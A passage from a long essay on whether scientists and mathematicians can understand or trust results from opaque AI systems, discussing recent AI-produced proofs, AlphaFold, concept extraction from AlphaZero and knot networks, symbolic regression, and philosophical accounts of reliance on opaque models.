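Their argument has limited force against the Riemann proof, because nobody thinks the theorem is trivial, and its many known consequences make it a contribution regardless of who understands the proof. The argument applies better to a machine that produces correct theorems nobody had a reason to ask about. Even when a result is plainly important, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects more from the ideas than from the result. He sees no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in them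 could do many new things, some of them practical.

### The Fields medallists and their critics

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. One of them, Terence Tao, posted their declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories regard solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, they wrote, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying it, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that large numbers of hastily announced answers will replace this process. They also raised questions about plagiarism and credit, and argued that ideas from AI will never fully develop unless mathematicians are willing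 to work on them.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with much of this. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 differ by 7, 19, 37, 61, those numbers differ by 12, 18, 24, and those differ by 6 each time. He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. This didn't help him prove the theorem, but he understood such sequences much better when he met them again in his studies.

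Gowers declined to sign mainly because he doesn't think understanding is every mathematician's primary goal. Some solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, had said in June that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding (Leiden University, 2026). Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both temperaments, and he didn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament was wrong.

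This is a reasonable objection to ranking the goals, but it does little to reassure the medallists. A problem-solver who values understanding as a means still loses something if the next problem needs an idea hidden in a proof nobody can read. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Gowers himself fears that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously while no human community really understands it.

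Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, expects the declaration to age badly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards for it have always changed. Geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation, and later to computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than anyone can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested, so Nguyen sees formally verified machine proofs as an addition to their tools. He also compares famous problems to finding longitude, which once occupied great minds but now takes no expertise because satellite navigation does it.

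Nguyen is right that nobody understands everything they rely on. But engineers understand satellite navigation, and human mathematicians wrote every part of the classification. On the day Alpöge released his code, neither he nor anyone else could vouch for all of its ideas. Using a theorem that no person understands is a much newer habit than using one that a colleague understands.

M. Levent Doğan, whose response appears alongside Nguyen's, partly blames mathematicians. He agrees that understanding matters more than accumulating results, but says universities have long rewarded people for accumulating them. He argues that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

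In *After Math*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) reject the idea that AI has solved these problems. They distinguish a logical notion of proof, which Lean code meets, from an intelligible one, which requires ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use. A real solution needs both, in their view, and OpenAI has so far given only an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem. They are equally critical of inspiring arguments with gaps, which can block progress because nobody knows whether the result is true or whether finishing the proof would earn any credit.

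This is partly a dispute over the word "solution", and most people would probably say a problem is solved once they know the answer for certain. The answer alone can matter a great deal. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy credits AI with helping him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and thinks he would otherwise probably have died without knowing the answer. De Toffoli and Duede can accept all of this and still say that an intelligible proof is missing.

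### How digested a result is

On 20 November Tao announced three results, all involving heavy use of AI, and listed them "in decreasing order of how 'digested'" they were (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

| Result | What people had to read | How far they had digested it |
|---|---|---|
| A singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction | A human-readable proof, with Lean code | Furthest of the three |
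| A singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force | A paper that is technically readable, with Lean code | The general strategy was broadly clear, but the proof still needed proper writing |
| The Generalised Riemann Hypothesis | Lean code only | Barely begun |

The Navier–Stokes strategy is one that experts had expected. It uses numerical calculation to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape on smaller and smaller scales, and then proves that an exact solution lies nearby. In the terms of Hamami and Morris, readers could see the top of the tree before anyone had written out the branches properly. All three results had Lean code, so the ordering has little to do with how sure people could be of them. (The Navier–Stokes case is a partial exception, since Hindustan Times noted that a numerical certificate on which the proof depends was still unreleased.)

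Tao wrote that the Riemann proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to the study of symmetry. Alpöge had chosen the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Tao thought it would help that people could ask a human author about the proof, but that author, Alpöge, warned that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

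Some number theorists were unimpressed. Maksym Radziwill of New York University told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that Alpöge's four-page note contains nonsensical statements and that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand, according to a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Conrad supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who wrote the rival proof.

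Others have started to explain the proof. Michael Rubinstein has drafted an exposition, and TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that researchers are working on shorter versions. It is unclear how much these efforts will reveal. In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao said that people prized the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

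An earlier result suggests what mathematicians can learn from a closer look at a proof. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same zeros. Mathematicians who studied it found many familiar ideas. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. His first impression was that the Riemann proof is quite different.

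OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, spared Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, some technical complications in his research, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. Kim is glad that someone has settled the question, but he doubts that anyone understands the proof and finds this a very strange position to be in.

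Kim needs only a theorem's statement to use it. Someone who knows that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares can apply this to 65 without having seen either proof. But the statement doesn't show how to adapt the result to a² + 2b². Kim is also in a worse position than people who rely on the Riemann Hypothesis. According to 72news.ru, nobody had yet checked the Hodge proof, so he lacked certainty as well as an explanation.

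### Whether machines can write the explanations too

Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but not at the rest of mathematics. If machines can also explain their proofs, mathematicians may not have to wait long for explanations. The AI researcher François Charton told Physics World that translation between Lean and ordinary mathematics can go both ways, so a formal proof can become a sketch and a set of lemmas that a person can work with. David Bessis, a mathematician quoted in the same article, thinks people will learn very little from such work the way some companies do it.

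Mathematics is a favourable case for machine explanations, because readers can test an explanation of a theorem line by line, however the machine found the result. The results so far are mixed. Experts cited by Vedomosti say OpenAI's hundreds of manuscripts include impressive work but also errors and unreadable text. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper doesn't fully match its verified code, so readers have to check the paper separately. Newer models may well do better, and explanation doesn't seem permanently beyond them.

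Even an excellent explanation needs a reader with the time and training to follow it. If machines release good explanations faster than people can study them, Gowers's fear about the literature could come true anyway. Aaronson mentions the option of leaving the understanding and the applications to AI too. That might continue to produce results, but it would abandon Thurston's goal.

### Proofs that are badly written and proofs that are too complex

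Some theorems may also have no proof a person could follow. A standard argument from logic shows that even the shortest proof of a theorem can be vastly longer than the theorem itself. Suppose there were a computable limit on the length of the shortest proof of any provable statement with n symbols. A program could then decide whether a statement is provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for a consistent system with enough arithmetic, so no such limit exists. For example, some provable statement with n symbols needs a proof longer than 10ⁿ symbols.

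The argument doesn't show that any famous theorem is one of these. Seventeen million lines is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and probably a very loose one. Formal proofs are longer than ordinary ones, and nobody has tidied this first version. Mathematicians usually shorten and reorganise their proofs, sometimes for generations. Avigad and Rebecca Morris traced the proofs of one theorem about primes from Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet's 1837 original to a 1927 version, and found that later authors had changed the concepts as well as the wording. If someone repairs Masullo's 940-page draft, it will already be a much shorter proof than the 17-million-line one.

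A long proof also isn't necessarily difficult. Its plan may fit on one page, and each branch may be short enough for some specialist to master. A community can then understand the proof even though no single member understands all of it, which is roughly the situation with the classification of finite simple groups.

A proof that nobody understands may just be badly explained, and better writing, new definitions or patient explanation by a machine could fix that. Or it may be too complex for any person to understand, and then rewriting it wouldn't help, though a different proof might. The two cases can look the same when a proof is first released. The quasi-Riemann proof contains familiar ideas, which suggests that it was mostly just badly explained. It is too early to say which is true of the Riemann proof. If people keep finding shorter versions and number theorists start to recognise a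 plan in them, the original code was probably just hard to read. But if every version still contains a million separate cases with nothing visible in common, people may have to settle for knowing that the hypothesis is true, at least until someone finds another proof.

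## How scientists learn from models that give no reasons

Biologists have relied on machine results without reasons for longer than mathematicians have. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind entered a neural network, AlphaFold 2, in a blind test of methods for predicting protein shapes, and most of its predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements. A predicted shape is a list of coordinates and, unlike even an unreadable proof, contains no argument that someone might eventually work out. Anyone who wants to know why the protein has that shape must look inside the network or do other research.

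### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Decades of this work had covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*).

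AlphaFold takes as input a protein's amino acid sequence, the sequences of related proteins, and the known structures of a few relatives, if there are any. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across the related sequences are probably close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold then predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens.

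*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone in the blind test was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. According to King, the public database now holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

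AlphaFold gives every amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how closely the predicted distances from that amino acid to its neighbours match the true ones. If researchers knew the true structure, they could calculate this accuracy by finding the share of distances that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, then averaging the four shares. Shares of 60, 80, 90 and 100 per cent, for example, average 82.5. During training, a small extra network learns to predict this average from AlphaFold's internal state.

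Jumper and colleagues checked the scores on 10,795 protein chains whose structures came out after the training data ended. The best-fitting line was

actual accuracy = 0.997 × predicted accuracy − 1.17

so a chain with a score of 90 had an actual accuracy of about 88.6 on average. The correlation was 0.76, which means that individual chains could still be well off the line. The scores give biologists good grounds for deciding which predictions to use, but no information about why a protein has its shape.

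### Why a shape doesn't explain folding

An explanation of folding would describe how a protein's loose chain reaches its final shape, including which parts come together first and which forces hold them there. Many routes could end in the same shape, so the final coordinates don't show which one the protein takes.

AlphaFold builds its answer gradually. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from a single prediction. For one bacterial protein, the right structure appeared within the first few layers, while for a small coronavirus protein, the network kept rearranging parts of the structure almost to the end.

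This sequence does not show how a protein folds. The part of the network that produces coordinates starts with every amino acid at the same point in space and lets the chain break apart as it moves the pieces, which no real protein does. AlphaFold is also much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, whereas a protein in a cell folds without information about related proteins.

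Training also pushes AlphaFold towards the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive it learned from. Some proteins fold only around a haem group, a molecule containing iron. AlphaFold can predict the right shape for such a protein even though its input doesn't include the haem. The prediction is useful, but someone who took it as an explanation of why the protein folds this way would wrongly conclude that it does so on its own.

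### Whether the networks have learned any physics

Newer "co-folding" models like AlphaFold 3 predict how a protein fits with another molecule, such as a drug. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position 80.5 per cent of the time, and 93.2 per cent when researchers specified the binding pocket, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*.

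In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested these models by altering the inputs in ways that, according to established chemistry, should affect how the molecules bind. A model that had learned the physics should, for example, stop placing a drug in a pocket once nothing there can hold it. The predictions differed notably from the expected behaviour, and the researchers suspect that the models overfit, that is, learned peculiarities of their training data.

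*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* supports that suspicion. It finds that the models' performance correlates strongly with how similar a test case is to the training data, regardless of how success is measured. Physical forces are the same in familiar and unfamiliar molecules, so the performance of a model that had learned them should depend much less on that similarity.

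Researchers who have looked inside folding models are more positive. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) compares three of them, ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, and focuses on simple structures such as the hairpin, in which two stretches of chain lie side by side, joined by a tight turn. A structural biologist would recognise the steps that produce a hairpin in the network. After a simple conversion, internal numbers from one model could replace another's at the corresponding stage. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) traces a circuit of recognisable features through ESMFold and confirms the links between them by intervening while the network runs.

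These results suggest that the networks represent and use real structural features. The agreement between models is weaker evidence that they have learned physics than it looks, because all three borrow heavily from AlphaFold's design and were trained on much the same structures. But failures with drug molecules don't show that the models have learned equally little about single proteins.

For some purposes the answer may not matter much. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for molecules that bind to a protein, in which AlphaFold 2's predicted structures led to about as many molecules, of similar quality, as experimental structures did.

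### Sullivan's case against worrying about opacity

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that "model simplicity and transparency are not needed for understanding phenomena". In her view, the limit on understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move house if too few of their neighbours resemble them. Someone who doesn't know how the model was coded can still learn from it that mild preferences may produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. To apply the model to a real city, they need evidence about why people there move.

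Sullivan draws a similar contrast between two equally opaque neural networks. One classifies photographs of skin, and people can learn something from it because medical research supports a link between how a mole looks and whether it is cancerous. The other is meant to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. People learn almost nothing about orientation from it, because very little evidence supports a link between orientation and facial features.

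Sullivan's view fits AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes well, because the evidence for them comes from blind tests, not from understanding the network. But that evidence does little to explain how proteins fold. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart objected that Sullivan leaves out explanations of how something actually happens. A barometer, for example, is reliably linked to storms and easy to understand, but it doesn't explain why they happen.

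### Beisbart's conditions

In 2025 Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, proposed a middle position. He considers a scientist who has trained an ordinary network without much knowledge of the subject, and who learns from its output that something is the case, say that it will be colder tomorrow. He then asks what else the scientist would need to understand why. By combining existing accounts of understanding, he arrives at five conditions:

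- The scientist has an explanation. This is an argument for the result that contains something extra, such as a law or a cause, and no irrelevant information. A network's run can always be written as an argument: these inputs are true, the weather depends on them as the network's function specifies, so this output is true. But nobody can tell whether that function breaks down into laws or causes without studying the network.
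- The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects. Many successful predictions suggest that any explanatory information in the network is right. They don't rule out that it describes a merely possible mechanism.
- The scientist accepts the explanation. They can't accept one they have never seen, though they can believe that the network contains one. Beisbart compares this to trusting that a friend knows where the party is.
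- The scientist can use the explanation to draw conclusions about changed cases. With practice they may learn to anticipate the network's output, or they can just run it on new inputs. Beisbart thinks neither is enough. The first ability doesn't come from an explanation, and the second belongs to the person and the computer together.
- The scientist has good reason to accept the explanation. Usually this means knowing that the network uses quantities that matter in the real system, and people tend to know which quantities matter only if they already know much of the explanation.

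An ordinary weather simulation may be just as hard to follow as a neural network, but its programmers put the equations of fluid motion into it. Beisbart therefore thinks the real obstacle to understanding the network is that people lack a description of what it does in terms of the thing it predicts, not that it is complex.

The conditions are hard to meet with a single prediction, but Beisbart accepts that scientists can learn more by running a model repeatedly. In one study he discusses, a climate model reproduced the observed warming when its input included human influences, but not when researchers left them out. This suggests that human influences are a cause of the warming, provided that changing the input doesn't also change some other cause the model omits. Even then, scientists don't learn the mechanism from these runs.

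Beisbart's argument deliberately leaves out networks whose design is adapted to a specific problem. AlphaFold is arguably one of these, since its designers built in a good deal of geometry and biology. That doesn't give its users an explanation of folding, but it does mean they know more about AlphaFold than Beisbart's scientist knows about the weather network.

### Opaque models as guides

Many scientists want the network to show them where to look for an explanation, not to provide one. Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that opacity does no harm in this role, because how someone comes across an idea is a separate question from what justifies it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Chemists could test the ring by experiment without knowing how the daydream produced it, and scientists can test an idea from a network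 in the same way.

Duede's defence covers only findings that get independent support. If a network's prediction is the only evidence that a protein has a certain shape, the case for that shape depends on how reliable the network is. Using an opaque model to choose which ideas to pursue can also waste time, or draw attention away from ideas the model doesn't pick out, even if every finding that passes independent checks is sound.

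In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Mario Krenn and colleagues distinguish three roles for AI. It can be a microscope that reveals what experiments can't yet show, a role that fits AlphaFold fairly well. It can be a source of inspiration, pointing to surprising patterns that people then work out for themselves. It can also be an agent of understanding, which grasps a new idea and can teach it to a human expert. They thought no system had yet filled the third role.

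### A theorem about knots

The best-known example of inspiration is from 2021, when Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with the Oxford mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by calculating invariants, quantities that don't change when the loop bends or stretches. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, and others are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature. Juhász and Lackenby suspected the two kinds were connected but didn't know how.

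The team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. It was right for about 78 per cent of new knots, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing, so the signature and the invariants had to be connected. The team then used feature attribution, which scores each input by how much a small change in it affects the network's error, averaged over many knots. Three inputs stood out, all describing the surface of a tube around the knot. A network trained on those three alone did about as well as the original.

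The three inputs are the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ and a real number λ. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. It turned out to be roughly twice the signature, σ. They first conjectured that the gap between the two is never more than a fixed multiple of the volume, plus a constant:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

Several large datasets supported this, but it was false, and the team constructed counterexamples. They then proved a corrected version:

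|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

Here r measures how narrow the space around the knot gets at its tightest point. Because r is rarely very small, the first version had looked right.

The case supports Duede, because the proof doesn't mention the network and nobody needs to trust the network to accept it. It also shows why he insists on separate justification, since the network's clues led experts to a false conjecture before a true one. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that the network's part was small and that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough. If he is right, the case is less impressive as an achievement of AI, but it is still as good an example of learning from a model.

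### Teaching grandmasters

Chess players had a more difficult problem, because the ideas they wanted to learn from their machine might have no names. AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and rates positions, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

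Their method has four steps:

1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagree about the best move. These probably involve ideas that it learned late.
2. Compare the continuation that AlphaZero prefers with ones that it rejects. At each move, record the network's internal numbers, z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for a rejected one. Then look for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every move. This v is the candidate concept.
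3. Teach the concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacks it, using example positions, and keep the concept only if the student then does better on new examples. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. Drop concepts that patterns from human games can reproduce as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games can. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

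| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but that seems too small. With that average and that mix of results, the standard error across the concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

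The bigger weakness is that the study describes no control group of players. The researchers ran such a comparison with the student networks, which improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Without a similar group of grandmasters, nobody can tell how much of the players' improvement came from the particular concepts and how much from a general lesson, such as "look for strange moves". Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think players at this level search for unusual ideas anyway.

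Players can match AlphaZero's move without understanding it, so their comments are useful evidence too. In one position a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to that square. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later sacrifice the queen and stand better. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster showed the kind of grasp that philosophers ask for, explaining in their own words why provoking the pawn helps White and what White could do with it next.

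Other lessons were less successful. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a concept that involves giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before being taught the concept but missed it on a new puzzle afterwards. Players also sometimes mentioned the right move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because of habits built up over their careers.

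AlphaZero comes closer than AlphaFold to Krenn's third role, but the researchers extracted its concepts and chose what to teach. They taught the concepts by example because they could describe them only roughly in words.

### Fitting a formula to a network

When a model works with measurable quantities, researchers can try to extract a formula instead. They can use symbolic regression, the formula search that failed to find Newton's law in the orbit-predicting network. An early program of this kind was BACON, from the 1970s and 1980s. As King describes it, BACON looked for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant. It could rediscover Kepler's third law from planets' distances from the sun (D, with the Earth's as 1) and the lengths of their years (P, in Earth years):

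| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries their ratio, D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. That product rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies it by D/P and gets D³/P², which is constant.

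Modern programs try far more formulas and weigh accuracy against length, but the number of possible formulas grows very fast with length. With the symbols m₁, m₂ and r and the four operations of arithmetic, there are 25,920 ways to write a formula containing four symbols, the length of m₁m₂/r². For eight symbols there are about 46 billion, though many are equivalent. The total force on one of ten bodies is a sum of nine such terms, or 36 symbols, so a blind search has no hope of finding it.

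In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues used a network that calculates a separate force for each pair of bodies and adds the forces up. They trained it on the observed motions of the solar system, then applied symbolic regression to the part that handles a single pair and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. The network also learned the bodies' masses during training.

Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Lemos and colleagues had built in Newton's second and third laws and the idea that bodies act on one another in pairs, so only the form of the force was left to find. Beisbart adds that the regression shows that certain numbers in the network match gravitational forces, but a person has to recognise them as forces.

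Symbolic regression is also limited to the variables and operations that someone gives it, and Breiman's Rashomon effect applies to its formulas as well. If the network is wrong, the formula will reproduce its mistakes. Even a correct formula may only describe a pattern without explaining it, as Kepler's third law does.

### When extraction works

For the knot theorem, the chess lessons and the rediscovered law of gravitation, experts had chosen quantities or positions that they already knew how to think about, and each idea was small enough for a person to use without the network. People could also test the ideas independently. The knot theorists had a proof, and astronomers have centuries of other evidence for Newton's law. The chess evidence is weaker here because the scoring took AlphaZero's move as the right answer, although a player can follow a line of play and see where it leads.

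Scientists can fail to extract an idea from a network even if it predicts very well. The network may have no general idea to extract, which seems likely for co-folding models that do well mainly on molecules like those in their training data. The experts may be looking for the wrong quantities, or the idea may conflict with what they have learned. There may also be no short account of folding.

The work on hairpins inside folding models is at an earlier stage than the knot theory work was when Juhász and Lackenby had only a conjecture. Biologists could test the proposed mechanism by changing the amino acids that are decisive for the network's prediction and measuring whether the real protein folds differently. Until they do, the findings describe only the networks, and it is a guess that real proteins fold by the same mechanism.

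## Whether a result can be trusted without an explanation

Drug researchers use AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes without waiting for an explanation of why proteins fold, because blind tests found most of the predictions accurate. Doctors may want to rely on an opaque diagnostic program in the same way, and mathematicians on a theorem whose proof nobody has read. Whether they should depends on what counts as a good reason to rely on a result.

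### Relying on a machine and trusting a person

Philosophers often use "trust" for something narrower than reliance. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), describes it as reliance on another person's good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed but not betrayed, because they were counting on his routine, not his concern for them. Reliance can also outlast trust. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers with nowhere else to go may still buy there, counting on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits.

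People rely on a calculator much as Kant's neighbours relied on him. Warranted trust in a machine therefore requires evidence that it will be right, but not a view on whether it means well. Trust in Baier's sense matters more for the people behind the machine. Anyone who runs a proof checker on the Riemann code can accept the theorem without trusting Anthropic, but those who accept OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory while the proof remains secret are trusting the company to be honest and careful.

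### The case for doing without explanations

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain, after half a century of use, why lithium stabilises mood. Trials and experience showed that these drugs worked. London argued that doctors can likewise rely on an opaque diagnostic system if tests show that it is accurate.

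London also thinks that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic breast cancer operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If an opaque system detects more disease than a readable one, a hospital that insists on the readable one will miss more cases.

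*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate one, and that this gives designers a reason to build it. Suppose an opaque system would correct 10 errors per thousand patients if doctors always followed it, and an interpretable one would correct 7. If doctors always follow the interpretable system but follow the opaque one only half the time, the opaque one corrects 5 and the interpretable one does more good. This is a sensible reason to build interpretable systems, but it depends on doctors' habits and doesn't show that the opaque system's answers are untrustworthy.

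The comparison with lithium supports trusting only systems that people have tested about as carefully as a drug. London himself wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, and he wants trials against standard care before hospitals adopt it. He also accepts that explanations can be more useful in a field like structural engineering, where people know the relevant causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will hold.

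Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, supports the step from good test results to justified belief. In Alvin Goldman's version, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compares such a process to an espresso machine. An unreliable machine can make a good cup by luck, but a reliable one that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which have far too many steps for anyone to check. In their "computational reliabilism", a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning, and opposes the idea that justification has to come from seeing how an algorithm works. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

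- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves the intended equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree. If they do, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one model.
- The history of successes and failures with such simulations.
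- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak evidence on its own.

Verification is more limited for a neural network, because nobody wrote down in advance the equations that the trained network should solve. The case for relying on a network therefore rests mainly on comparing its output with the truth.

Goldman holds that a person can be justified in a belief without knowing that the process that produced it is reliable. This seems too lenient when someone believes a printout from a program of unknown origin. Durán and Formanek therefore add that researchers who call a checking method reliable must be able to give reasons for thinking so. Each reason may then need another, and they admit that they can't say where the chain ends. Explanations have the same problem, since someone who follows the keypad algebra relies on their own memory and skill. *Epistemology gives a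 Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the reasons that reliability provides as defeasible, meaning that new evidence can override them.

Defenders of opaque systems can also point out that scientists have personally checked little of what they know. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) discusses a particle physics experiment reported by 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. According to *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007), Hardwig became interested in the subject because he noticed that he believed many things without having his own evidence for them, and that he lacked the time and ability to collect it all.

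If a physicist may rely on a colleague's calculation without following it, it seems inconsistent to refuse to rely on a machine with a better record. In 2025 Ortmann argued on similar grounds that relying on AI in science requires only established reliability. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, object that a colleague understands the calculation and can answer questions about it, whereas nobody may understand the machine's output. This difference is real, but they allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge, so their objection concerns what else scientists want from a result, not whether to believe it.

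### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

A good record is evidence only about cases like the ones in the record, and it can be hard to tell which cases those are. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of records, a network had an 86 per cent chance of giving a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. For logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors, the chance was 77 per cent.

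Another method produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide which patients to send home would have withheld the intensive care that was keeping asthmatic patients alive.

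More tests on similar records would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in them had also received intensive care. A trial in which the system decided who went home could have revealed it, but only by putting people in danger.

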